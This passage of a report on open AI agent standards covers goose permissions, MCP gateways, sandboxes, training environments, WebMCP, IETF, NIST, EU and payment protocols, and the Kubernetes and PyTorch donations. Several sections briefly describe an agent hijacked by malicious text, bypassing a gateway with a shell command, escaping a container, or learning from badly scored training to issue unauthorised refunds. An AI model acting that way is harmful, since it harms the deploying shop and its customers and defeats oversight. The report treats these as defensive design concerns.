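Goose runs the usual agent loop with whichever model the user chooses, including one on the user's own computer. It gets many of its tools from extensions, which connect through MCP. For repeated work, users can write a "recipe" that combines instructions, parameters, extensions and settings.

In Jain's example, a developer has to audit more than 20 codebases. The recipe contains the audit checklist and a parameter for each codebase's location. Its settings specify the model and limit the number of turns. Goose can start the recipe every Thursday, before Friday's release, and works until it finishes the audit or reaches the turn limit.

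### What goose asks before it acts

goose's documentation describes four permission modes:

| Mode | What goose does |
|---|---|
| Completely autonomous | Changes and deletes files and uses extensions without asking |
| Manual approval | Asks the user to confirm tool calls |
| Smart approval | Approves low-risk actions itself and asks about the rest |
| Chat only | Talks to the user but uses no tools |

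Goose ran in autonomous mode by default, so a user who changed nothing had an agent that could delete files without asking. MCP requires users to consent to operations, but goose's default had more effect on what these users saw. In October 2026 the maintainers began prompting users to choose a mode during first-time setup, and in November they removed the chat mode.

Even in the two approval modes, goose requests approval only for tools it classifies as able to change something. It relies on the user's model provider to distinguish these from read-only tools, and the documentation calls this a "best effort". The company whose model proposes an action may therefore also influence whether goose requests the user's approval for it. Users in these modes can set a firmer limit by marking a tool "Never Allow", according to goose's *Managing Tool Permissions*.

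A scheduled recipe may run when nobody is present to approve its actions. For such cases, Jones (2026), in *goose Doubles Down on Open in Latest Two Releases*, describes a better method, in which whoever runs goose writes a hook that blocks a tool call before it happens, for example to protect certain files. The hooks follow a shared specification, so other agents that support it can use the same rules. Since October, goose has also applied an agent's hooks, permission mode and approvals to any helper agents that agent starts.

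### A testing ground for MCP

At an MCP conference in April 2026, Alex Hancock, a Block engineer who helps maintain both goose and MCP's Rust library, asked who had an idea for improving MCP or agents. Nearly everyone raised a hand, but far fewer kept their hands up when asked if they had a project with real users on which to test it. AAIF's *Where New MCP Ideas Go to Become Real* (2026) reports Hancock's argument that goose can provide such a project.

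goose announced support for MCP Apps, the extension for interactive displays, on 6 January 2026, 20 days before the extension became official. Its blog had already described the experimental MCP-UI in August 2025. Developers could therefore try the displays in a working agent while the standard was still changing.

Ideas tried in goose don't always last. In December 2025 the blog also promoted sampling, one of the features that MCP's maintainers deprecated the following July.

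### Who maintains goose since the donation

Block announced the donation in December 2025, but the code stayed in its GitHub organisation for another four months. In *goose repo and site migrating to aaif*, Neale (2026) announced the move to a new organisation on 7 April and told users that everything else would stay the same.

goose's governance document calls for three to seven Core Maintainers, who decide major changes by majority vote. They hold their posts as individuals and choose new Core Maintainers themselves. If they are deadlocked, goose's creator, Bradley Axen, casts the deciding vote. This is a weaker power than the veto of MCP's Lead Maintainers, because Axen can't overrule a majority. LF Projects must approve any change to the governance rules.

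Participation has grown since the donation. AAIF's project page, *goose*, lists 4,280 contributors from 914 organisations, up from 2,849 contributors and 574 organisations in an earlier AAIF snapshot. Both sets of figures come from the AAIF's website, so they don't show participation before the foundation existed. They are also running totals, which would keep rising even if most of the early contributors had left. The April 2026 release is a better sign of current activity, with 136 changes from more than 40 people, according to NewReleases' *github aaif-goose/goose v1.30.0*.

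These figures don't measure how much of the work Block's employees still do. Block (2026) announced in March that a reorganisation had affected some staff who contributed to its open-source projects, though it didn't name goose. It promised to let former maintainers keep their access where appropriate. Hancock was still at Block in April, and Jain maintains goose with a grant. If Block cut its contribution further, other people would have the legal right and technical access to continue the work, but someone would have to pay for their time.

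### One request through a gateway

Goose's permissions apply only to goose. A company that uses several agents can set common limits by sending their traffic through a gateway such as agentgateway, which handles requests to models, MCP servers, A2A agents and ordinary web services.

Suppose the online shop has an agent that answers customers' questions. The agent needs to read customer records, but only staff may issue refunds. One MCP server offers a `get_customer` tool and another offers `issue_refund`. The shop puts agentgateway in front of both servers. The AAIF (2026) lists features that cover each of the following steps:

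1. **Identity check.** The agent's client connects with a signed token that identifies it as `support-agent`. The gateway checks the signature and rejects the request if the token is invalid.
2. **Tool filtering.** The client asks for a list of tools. The gateway combines the two servers' lists but leaves out `issue_refund`, so the model never sees a description of it.
3. **Policy.** The model requests `get_customer`, and the gateway compares the call with the shop's rules. It checks every call, because a model could learn the name of a hidden tool from a document or a malicious message.
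4. **Forwarding.** The call passes, so the gateway sends it to the customer database and returns the record.
5. **Logging.** The gateway records which agent made the call, which tool it used and when.

The rule in step 3 could be a single line:

```text
jwt.sub == "support-agent" && mcp.tool.name == "get_customer"
```

The first half checks the identity in the token, the second half checks the name of the tool, and both have to match. The shop could also set a limit of, say, 60 calls a minute, in case a faulty or hijacked agent tries to copy the whole database.

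| What the agent sends | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| A request with an expired token | Refuses it at the identity check |
| A request for the list of tools | Returns `get_customer` only |
| A call to read one customer's record | Forwards and logs it |
| A call to `issue_refund` | Refuses and logs it |
| 500 record requests in one minute | Forwards 60 and refuses 440 |

When the gateway blocks a refund, the payment server never receives the call. The client adds the error to the prompt, and the model can tell the customer that a staff member will have to help. Unlike an instruction in a skill or an AGENTS.md file, the block doesn't depend on the model obeying it.

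### What the gateway can miss

A gateway can block only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent's computer also holds a password for the payment system, the agent could use a shell command to contact that system directly. Tetrate, a company that helps develop Agent Router, says most coding agents will send their model requests through the gateway once a user changes two settings. That makes a gateway easy to install, but someone could change the settings back. The shop therefore has to block the direct route and keep the payment password away from the agent.

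The rule in the example is also crude, because it lets the agent read any customer's record, including those of people who aren't part of the conversation. If the shop later allowed an `update_customer` tool that could add store credit, the agent could give away money without calling `issue_refund`. The shop has to anticipate such cases when it writes the rules that the gateway enforces.

### Whose control a gateway strengthens

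A gateway mainly gives more control to the organisation that deploys the agent. The shop writes the rules, decides which agents they cover and keeps the logs. Solo.io, which donated agentgateway, can't change the shop's refund rule, and neither can the company that makes the model. MCP's maintainers influence how easily a gateway can read a request, but they don't decide which requests it lets through.

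The shop also becomes less dependent on its model provider, because either gateway lets it move an agent to another company's model without rewriting the agent. The new model may behave differently, but the gateway will still block its refund requests.

Employees and customers don't necessarily gain any control. An employee may be unable to use a tool the company has blocked, and the gateway's operator may be able to read the prompts that pass through it. The deploying company can also lose some control to a supplier. Tetrate sells an enterprise edition of Agent Router and offers a hosted version, which sends customers' agent traffic through Tetrate's systems.

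### Why the AAIF hosts two gateways

In *AAIF Adds AI Gateway to Open Source Project Portfolio*, an article from June 2026, Mazin Gilbert, the AAIF's executive director, argued that companies gain no competitive advantage from building their own gateways, and he wanted them to standardise on agentgateway instead. Three months later, the foundation accepted Agent Router, which does much of what agentgateway does.

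| | agentgateway | Agent Router |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Solo.io | Bloomberg and Tetrate, within the Envoy project |
| Joined the Linux Foundation or began public development | August 2025 | October 2024 |
| Joined the AAIF | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Main traffic | Models, MCP, A2A and ordinary web services | Models and MCP tools |
| Foundation of the software | A new program written in Rust | Envoy, an established program for routing network traffic |
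| Contributors | More than 300, from over 60 organisations | 132, from 21 organisations |

The overlap comes from the projects' separate histories. Solo.io created agentgateway and gave it to the Linux Foundation (2025) before the AAIF existed. Agent Router began when Bloomberg's engineers grew tired of handling each model provider's format and login method separately. They took the problem to the Envoy community in the summer of 2024 and worked with Tetrate on it. The AAIF (2026) says that moving Agent Router out of Envoy would bring it closer to other agent software, but doesn't explain why the foundation needs a second gateway.

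Agent Router could meet the AAIF's entry requirements even if the foundation already hosted a similar project. Bloomberg has a vote on the Technical Committee, but there is no public evidence that this affected the decision.

Tetrate argues that companies don't want "N different gateways", but this only supports having one gateway inside each company, and two projects can compete to provide it. Having two gateway projects does less harm than having two rival protocols, because an agent that uses MCP can work through either gateway. The projects still duplicate work, and a company that switches between them would have to rewrite at least some of its rules because their configuration formats differ.

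Bloomberg, Nutanix, AMD, Tetrate and Netflix share Agent Router's nine maintainer seats. None of them has a majority, which gives companies a reason to trust Agent Router as an alternative.

### OpenSandbox and the commands a gateway can't see

An agent can do damage without contacting an outside service, for example by deleting files on its own machine. Alibaba's OpenSandbox runs agents and their code in isolated environments. Its protocol covers requests to manage a sandbox, such as starting or stopping it, and requests to run something inside it. Developers can use the same requests whether the sandbox runs on Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, or on a large Kubernetes system.

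The shop could run its customer-service agent in a sandbox that holds no payment passwords and can reach only the gateway. A shell command could then damage the sandbox's files, but it couldn't contact the payment system directly. The protection depends on how the shop configures the sandbox. An ordinary Docker container also shares the core of its host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let code escape. OpenSandbox lets teams add their own runtimes, which could provide stronger isolation.

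OpenSandbox is partly a specification because other software can implement its protocol. Xiaobin Xu, who leads development infrastructure at Alibaba, said the company didn't want OpenSandbox's future "to be defined by a single company".

### OpenEnv and behaviour learned in training

OpenEnv can affect a model during training, before anyone deploys it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in a simulated environment, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each environment used to need a separate connection to each training program. OpenEnv packages an environment as a service with two standard interfaces. The agent reaches its tools through MCP, and the training software uses Gym, an established interface for starting a task, taking a step and receiving a score.

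A developer could build a simulated shop with the same two tools as the real one. The environment might award a point when the agent solves a customer's problem and deduct one when it requests a refund without permission. A model trained there could learn to pass refunds to staff, and it would then behave the same way in any client. If the environment rewarded only quick solutions, the model might learn to issue refunds freely.

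OpenEnv standardises how environments connect, but each environment's author still decides how to score agents. The common format makes environments easier to share, including badly scored ones. Training also doesn't guarantee how an agent will handle a particular request, so the real shop would still need its gateway.

### Evidence of production use

Goose has the longest record inside a company. *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that Block's engineers save eight to ten hours a week through AI automation. The page doesn't separate goose's share of those savings from that of other tools.

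Agent Router has the best public evidence of use among the four other projects. It lists 11 adopters, including Bloomberg, Tencent Cloud, the Japanese internet company LY Corporation and the National Research Platform. Bloomberg, Tetrate and Nutanix are hardly independent adopters, since they also hold maintainer seats. The AAIF doesn't report how much traffic the adopters send through the software or how many harmful requests it has stopped.

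The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) lists Adobe, Salesforce and Microsoft among the companies that contribute code to agentgateway, but a contributor may not run the software in production. In an AAIF announcement, Ben Burtenshaw of Hugging Face said that OpenEnv's committee was sharing what its members had "built and used" at Microsoft, Prime Intellect and other companies. He didn't identify any released model trained with OpenEnv. The same announcement lists possible uses for OpenSandbox, including coding agents and reinforcement learning, but doesn't name any company that runs it in production.

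## Agent standards made by public bodies and payment companies

Web and internet standards bodies, a US government agency, Europe's official standards organisations and several payment companies write agent standards outside the AAIF. Almost none of this work is binding. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which regulates certain uses of AI rather than agents as such.

### WebMCP, a draft already in use

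The best-known agent project at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. An online shop, for example, could give its product pages an `add_to_basket` tool, which the agent would call instead of using screenshots to work out where to click. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, as in MCP, but it runs inside the page with the customer's login and is available only while the page is open.

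W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group publishes the draft *WebMCP*, which carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. The draft's editors work for Microsoft and Google. Anyone can join a W3C community group without paying for W3C membership (W3C, 2026).

Google's Chrome team released an early preview of WebMCP on 10 February 2026, and by August, OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products, according to Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, found it in a public Chrome trial and in ChatGPT's built-in browser in September. Nabors argues that Google and OpenAI have the most to gain from a web that agents can use easily.

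The group planned in May to ask W3C's accessibility, privacy, security and architecture reviewers for early comments, and those reviews were still under way in August, according to W3C minutes. In the architecture group's discussion, recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation*, one participant worried about privacy and predicted, "This will be exploited." The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group urged people to comment before "implementation momentum" made the design effectively permanent. Developers who started early have had to keep rewriting their code because the editors removed two functions in March, replaced another weeks later and then moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser.

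#### Who asks for consent

W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025) records the group's December 2025 discussion of how a user should approve a destructive action, such as cancelling an order. Johann Hofmann of Google suggested that the specification could require consent with a "MUST", the standard term for an obligation, but he also said that web specifications don't dictate the exact screen a browser shows. Brandon Walderman of Microsoft pointed out that a browser extension might skip the consent check. Others worried that the website and the agent would both ask the user the same question.

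Nine months later the matter was still unresolved. A website can mark a tool as read-only or warn that its output contains text from strangers, but both labels are only hints. The draft also names a function for pausing to ask the user. In a copy from April, the browser instructions for this function consisted of the word "TODO", and the security and privacy section was empty. Nabors found that the function still had no binding steps in September.

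The group protected the interests of disabled people, who might never attend its meetings. Some participants had considered reusing ARIA for agents. ARIA labels help screen readers describe a page to blind users. The group rejected the idea because websites might start writing the labels for agents and make their pages harder for disabled people to use.

#### The link to the AAIF

W3C's architecture reviewers had told the group that their "loudest concern is that MCP is not going to last". Two days after the AAIF's launch, the group's chair, Anssi Kostiainen of Intel, presented MCP's move to a neutral foundation as an answer to that concern. Kostiainen was working with W3C staff to formalise coordination with the AAIF, and Vasilii Trofimchuk of Block offered to help. The agenda Kostiainen sent the group for January 2026 included a preliminary proposal. This is the closest the AAIF has come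 to a formal link with a public standards body, but neither side appears to have announced a finished agreement.

### The IETF debates whether to start

Working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) decide by "rough consensus", which means they deal with objections rather than count votes. A steering group approves the final documents. Before a working group is formed, participants hold an open session to find out whether the subject deserves one.

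On 23 July 2026, 368 people attended a session in Vienna on protocols for agents. Presenters from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, none of which was a Platinum member of the AAIF, proposed a common layer beneath MCP and A2A that would keep track of a piece of work across several agents, networks and types of media. In their example, a traveller tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the cancellation has to reach every agent involved in the hotel booking.

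The chairs asked for a non-binding show of hands. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft, gives these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should it form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
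| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people therefore wanted a group, but not the one proposed, and far fewer were willing to build its protocols than to write about them. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer when both already handled this kind of information at scale. Maxwell Gerber noted that the proposal would add a session layer when MCP was about to remove sessions, which it did five days later. But Jonathan Rosenberg, who had helped to draft an earlier charter, concluded that MCP's trouble with sessions was evidence that agents needed a better design.

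Ted Hardie suggested that the group could define how context passes between organisations and leave MCP and A2A in place. Stephen Farrell was more sceptical, because the permissions that agents would have to pass along were very complicated and nobody had shown that agents could pass them along safely. He thought the IETF might wait for a working example and then fill the gaps.

The IETF can't impose a result on the AAIF's projects. In their slides, the chairs wrote of MCP and A2A that "we cannot direct it". *Agent Communication Protocols*, the IETF proposal, relied on people in both communities to exchange information. There was some contact of this kind in Vienna. Someone from MCP had suggested changes to the charter, and Sam Betts hoped the group would adopt terms from a taxonomy the AAIF was preparing.

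#### Narrower work at the IETF

Two existing working groups have more limited tasks. AI Preferences is defining a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may use their content for purposes such as training. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, points out that the group doesn't enforce those preferences or check whether anyone has respected them. Web Bot Auth is defining cryptographic signatures that automated visitors can use to identify themselves to websites. According to its announcement, the group was due to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but Flanagan described the work as still in progress in October.

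An Internet-Draft may have "IETF" on its cover without the IETF's backing, because any individual can submit one. A draft expires after six months unless the author renews it. One framework for agent protocols, published as a draft in June, expires on 25 December 2026. The IETF says it is inappropriate to cite drafts as anything other than work in progress.

### NIST supports standards that industry writes

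The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency whose technical guidance is mostly voluntary. On 17 February 2026, it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative led by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Werner (2026) in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a programme of technical meetings and studies of gaps in existing standards. NIST wants agents to work securely for their users and to interoperate. It also wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", a national aim that the IETF and W3C don't share. Early in 2026 the agency asked for public comments on agent security and on how organisations should identify and authorise agents. Anyone could respond, but NIST's staff decide what to publish.

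Because the initiative promotes "industry-led" standards and open protocols, NIST is more likely to support work like the AAIF's than to write a rival to MCP. NIST's guidance could still become binding if a government department or a large customer wrote it into contracts. There is no sign of a formal agreement between NIST and the AAIF, although other public bodies have joined the foundation. The New South Wales government, for instance, became an Associate member in May.

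### European standards with legal effect

In 2023 the European Commission asked two official standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support the AI Act. Experts take part through their national standards bodies, which vote on the results. European consumer and trade-union organisations can contribute but have no vote.

Companies are freer to ignore these standards than to ignore MCP, because they can comply with the Act in another way. But if a company follows a standard that the Commission has officially cited, regulators must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a reason to adopt the standard even if no competitor has.

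The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, but none is specific to agents. The rules these standards support mainly concern "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. An agent that rejects job applications could therefore fall under the rules even if it used the same client and version of MCP as an agent that reports faulty postcodes, which normally would not.

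The organisations missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards. In November that year, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

### One purchase, several payment protocols

Payment companies and AI companies moved faster than public bodies. Between May 2025 and January 2026, they launched at least five specifications for agents that buy things. *AI Agent Standards* (Green, 2026) includes one of them, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), among standards that mostly solve different problems at different layers.

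Suppose a customer asks an assistant to buy walking boots from the online shop for no more than £90.

1. **Discovery and checkout.** With UCP, the shop publishes a file that lists what it supports, such as checkout and order tracking. The assistant reads the file, opens a checkout and receives the full price. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol does a similar job. The shop supplies a list of products, and the assistant creates and completes an order through a fixed set of requests.
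2. **Identifying the agent.** Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the assistant signs its requests so that the shop can tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot. The protocol uses the same kind of web signature as Web Bot Auth.
3. **Authorisation.** Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the customer's approval in a signed "mandate". A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price. One who is away signs limits beforehand, and the assistant can buy boots that fall within them.
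4. **Payment.** In OpenAI and Stripe's system, the assistant gives the shop a token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount. The shop charges the token without giving the assistant the customer's card number.

x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, suits a different purchase. The shop's own agent could use it to buy one address lookup for a fraction of a penny. The supplier's server answers the first request with "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had hardly any use before, and states a price. The agent's software signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request.

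| Specification | Part of the purchase | Launched by |
|---|---|---|
| UCP | Discovery and checkout | Google, with Shopify and large retailers |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout and passing on payment details | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Identifying the agent | Visa, with Cloudflare |
| AP2 | Proof of the customer's approval | Google, with payment companies |
| x402 | Direct payment for data and online services | Coinbase |

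The companies in the last column decided what the first versions contained. None of the five standards is among the AAIF's ten projects, although the foundation has a working group on agentic commerce and Stripe joined as a Gold member in May 2026. A shop that wants customers from both Google's and OpenAI's assistants may have to support two checkout protocols. A2A's merger with IBM's protocol removed a similar duplication.

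These specifications can help establish what happened if the assistant buys the wrong boots. An AP2 mandate might show that the customer approved the price but not the size. Who bears the cost still depends on consumer law and the contracts between the shop, the banks and the card network. Those contracts also let a company such as Visa make a technical rule a condition of using its network, which the AAIF cannot do.

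A protocol also cannot settle whether a shop has to accept an agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over customers who shopped on Amazon through Perplexity's browser agent, and won an order blocking the agent from its site. An appeals court lifted the order on 4 August 2026, but the case continues. Nabors reads the decision as saying that when an agent acts under a user's direction, its access counts as the user's own.

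Public bodies are at an earlier stage. PPC Land reported that W3C and GS1, the organisation behind most product barcodes, planned a workshop in Zurich on shopping agents and asked anyone interested to submit use cases or gaps in existing standards by 26 June 2026. All five commercial specifications had been public for months by then.

### Speed, patents and people who aren't members

The AAIF's projects can move much faster than the IETF. MCP Apps became an official extension 66 days after its proposal. At the IETF, Rosenberg and a colleague circulated a possible charter for agent protocols in November 2025, and eight months later participants were still debating the scope. The comparison favours MCP because it already had maintainers and users, while the IETF was still deciding whether to create a group. WebMCP shows that browser makers don't have to wait for a public body before they release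 a product.

| Where | Who can take part | Who decides | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, at the AAIF | Anyone, but formal proposals depend on existing members of the project | Maintainers, with a veto for the Lead Maintainers | Contributors license patents that their contributions need |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Working groups by rough consensus, then a steering group | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of, but need not license them for free |
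| W3C community group | Anyone who accepts the contributor agreement | The group | Partial commitments from contributors |
| W3C working group | Member organisations and invited experts | The group by consensus, with one vote per member if it has to vote | Participants commit to free licences for essential patents |
| CEN and CENELEC | Experts chosen through national bodies | National bodies | Holders may offer licences for a reasonable fee |

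In January 2026, Kostiainen described the partial W3C patent policy covering WebMCP as a way to make early work easy and open to individuals. By June, the group was preparing to move WebMCP to a working group, whose patent commitments are broader. Until that process is complete, a company that builds WebMCP into its product has less protection against patent claims than it would with a finished W3C standard.

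Testing requirements also differ. MCP requires a conformance test for each new protocol feature, and before finalizing a standard, W3C expects evidence that independent products can implement it. The IETF doesn't certify products. Under the AI Act, the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, but authorities can investigate and fine them.

Open participation lets outsiders be heard but doesn't give them equal influence, because following the mailing lists and reading the drafts takes time, and companies can pay people to do it full time. The IETF and W3C publish detailed objections from people outside the companies that lead a project. The AAIF's Technical Committee meets in public, but only Platinum members vote. European standards bodies answer to national members, and the European Commission can refuse to give a standard legal effect. Nobody outside MCP has comparable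 power over the specification's text, since LF Projects can refuse only changes to MCP's governance.

### Safety requirements, as obligations and as advice

A "MUST" in a technical specification does not by itself create a legal duty. It marks what developers have to do to claim that their product conforms. Four safety requirements show how much the texts require.

| Requirement | In agent specifications | In the AI Act, for high-risk systems |
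|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | Signatures are available through A2A, Web Bot Auth and Visa's protocol, but an agent can operate without them | No general duty for an agent to identify itself with a signature |
| Logging | No common audit format yet | Systems must record events automatically, and organisations using them must normally keep logs for at least six months |
| Human approval | MCP requires consent, WebMCP has no binding steps, and AP2 records a signed approval | Makers must design systems so that people can oversee them |
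| Stopping | A2A has a request to cancel a task, which the other agent may be unable to carry out | People overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button |

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every tool call. A recruitment agent could make hundreds of calls by itself as long as a trained person could understand its results, overrule them and stop it. Meeting those duties may still require records from several companies' software, and the Act doesn't specify how the companies should exchange them.

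The IETF began to consider that problem at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The agenda for a session called AUDIT included a proposed charter, the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, and cases such as an agent that sets up a company's cloud services. A common format could let the online shop trace a mistaken refund through a supplier's agent, but it would also give both companies a more detailed record of the customer's activity.

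Safety can also end up as no group's responsibility. The draft charter debated in Vienna put the security of agents' behaviour out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol should at least produce signals that help applications detect misuse. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected the group behind OAuth to handle what agents may do. Because OAuth credentials expire and an investigation may start long afterwards, Naveed Ihsanullah then asked who would record the person or company responsible for an agent, but the minutes include no answer.

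Stopping an agent is a related problem. Pamela Dingle said in Vienna that starting a session is easy but revoking one is hard, especially if the agent can no longer be reached. If the shop's agent has passed a task to a supplier's agent, which has delegated to a third, a stop button in the shop's client halts only the shop's agent. The shop would need each of the other companies to accept the cancellation and pass it on, and none of the agent specifications in the table can make them do so.

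## Whether donation spreads control, judged by Kubernetes, PyTorch and the arguments on each side

The AAIF's first donations are a year old, so nobody yet knows their long-term effects. Two earlier donations have longer records. Google gave Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in 2015. Meta moved PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks, to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Outside companies gained influence over both projects, but the donors kept much of theirs.

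### Kubernetes after the donation

Google and the software company Red Hat made 83% of contributions to Kubernetes before it formally joined CNCF in March 2016. By June 2023 their share was 46%, according to CNCF's *Project Journey Report* (2023), which counts reviews, comments and problem reports as well as code. The decline may not have been steady, since CNCF (2019) put the two companies' share of code at 35%, but that figure may not be comparable with the others.

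Google and Red Hat made more contributions over time, but other companies' contributions grew faster, and the number of contributing companies rose from 731 to 8,012. The two still made nearly half of all contributions. In an undated post, Google Cloud said Google had made 128,000 code contributions in 12 months, ten times as many as any other public cloud provider.

Leadership of Kubernetes spread further among companies than the work did. Kubernetes (2019) announced the first Steering Committee whose seven members had all been elected by the community. Google, Red Hat and VMware each employed two of them, and a smaller company, Loodse, employed one. According to daily.dev's *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results*, the four new members elected in 2025 worked for Microsoft, DaoCloud, Minimus and Defense Unicorns. The other three had been elected in 2024 for two-year terms,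 and two of them worked for Google. Google employees therefore held two of the seven seats in both 2019 and 2025, while most of the other employers changed.

Until August 2018, three years after the donation, Google also kept control of the systems that tested Kubernetes and distributed its downloads, according to Converge Digest's *Google hands over management of Kubernetes project to the community* (2018). It then handed their management to the community but continued to supply the computers, through $9 million in credits for its cloud service, according to the Linux Foundation's *CNCF receives 9 million from Google to fund Kubernetes*.

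Many companies have built businesses on Kubernetes. By 2023 CNCF had certified products from more than 100 partners and listed 254 certified service providers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell hosted versions. Google's rivals could therefore profit from its donation, but these figures don't measure how the revenue was divided.

### Who contributed more to PyTorch

The effect of a donation is easier to see with PyTorch, because its code was already open and the move in September 2022 gave nobody new permission to use it. The donation created a board on which Meta sat with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. PyTorch (2022) announced that the board would make business decisions and that the existing maintainers would keep control of technical ones.

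In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) tested whether this change encouraged other companies to contribute. Their theory concerns what economists call "hold-up". A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its chips. If Meta alone controls PyTorch, it can later drop support for those chips and make that code worthless. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear, because it can keep using the open code. Giving up control should therefore encourage chip makers more than application developers.

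The researchers collected 42 months of contribution records, from April 2020 to September 2023, for 4,138 people. They identified employers from email addresses and online profiles, and recorded whether each person changed the code in each month. They treated April to September 2022 separately, because Meta and the Linux Foundation were already discussing the plan with some companies. Then they compared how participation changed across groups over the same period.

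Their estimates give these average chances that a person in each group contributed in a given month:

| Contributors | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta employees | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Employees of outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers only | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Application developers and cloud providers only | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
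| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report that participation rose by 25.7% among outside companies and 47.1% among chip makers, but they divided the increases by the later rates. Relative to the earlier rates, participation rose by about 35% among outside companies and doubled among chip makers.

The result for chip makers is more reliable. After the announcement, the increase was statistically significant for chip makers but not for outside companies as a whole. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could have made chip makers more interested in AI software generally, so Yue and Nagle also examined TensorFlow, a similar toolkit that Google continued to control. Chip makers' participation in TensorFlow didn't rise relative to that of other companies.

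Participation in PyTorch grew little overall, because Meta employees' participation fell sharply after the announcement and offset most of the growth elsewhere. The researchers point out that a donor has less reason to invest in something it no longer controls. They can't show that the donation caused Meta's decline, because Meta chose when to donate and may have been planning to cut back anyway.

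A seat on the board made no clear difference to how much a company contributed. Microsoft and Amazon were founding members and didn't contribute more afterwards, while chip makers outside the original board accounted for the increase in contributions. Technical control also changed less than one might expect from the new board. As of July 2024, only Meta employees could take the final step in adding a change to PyTorch, because Meta ran its own products on the same code.

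The study covers a single donation and has no control group, because the change could have affected every group in the data. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although neither had a role in the analysis.

### How closely they resemble agent specifications

Kubernetes and PyTorch are better precedents for goose or agentgateway than for MCP because they are large pieces of software. Such software needs constant work from many engineers, and a company that does much of that work gains influence. MCP is a specification, a short text that a few people can maintain, so the power to approve changes matters more than the number of changes a company submits.

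Kubernetes is the closer match to MCP, because thousands of products depend on its interface. But Kubernetes was more mature when Google donated it than MCP is now. Surtani notes that it drew on a decade of experience with Borg, Google's internal system, and that cloud computing was nearly ten years old by then. Agent technology is about two years old. MCP's design is still changing, and its maintainers removed sessions 20 months after the protocol's release, so control over its future is probably worth more than control over a settled design.

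The PyTorch study suggests that MCP's donation should most benefit companies that have built hundreds of MCP servers. PyTorch's application developers had little to fear from Meta because the interface they used was unlikely to change much. MCP's maintainers do change the interface, so companies with hundreds of servers are in a similar position to PyTorch's chip makers. A team with an AGENTS.md file is safer, since it can rename the file or copy the text. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction. MCP's growth since December 2025 can't confirm it, because the whole market for agents was growing too.

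### Switching and building without permission

Supporters argue that open agent protocols let customers leave a vendor. In the brief *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss contend that technology companies lock in users by hoarding their data. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Policy Brief from AI Disclosures Project* (2025), they see MCP as a way to separate that data from any one AI product. If the online shop keeps its customer records behind an MCP server, it can connect a different company's agent without moving the records.

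Three of the brief's writers later contributed to *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2,874 MCP servers. The ten most popular servers had 45.7% of all GitHub stars, and the top 10% had 88.3%. Stars are a poor measure of use, but the pattern suggests that many agents depend on a few services. The researchers warn that protocols may "simply relocate bottlenecks". A customer who can change agents freely may still have no substitute for a popular server.

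Surtani emphasises the freedom to build, arguing that a single owner can decide with each release how open a project will be. "A protocol owned by one vendor is private property," he told the AAIF's October 2026 conference (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*). Jim Zemlin, who leads the Linux Foundation, says developers can take part without becoming members, according to WorkOS.

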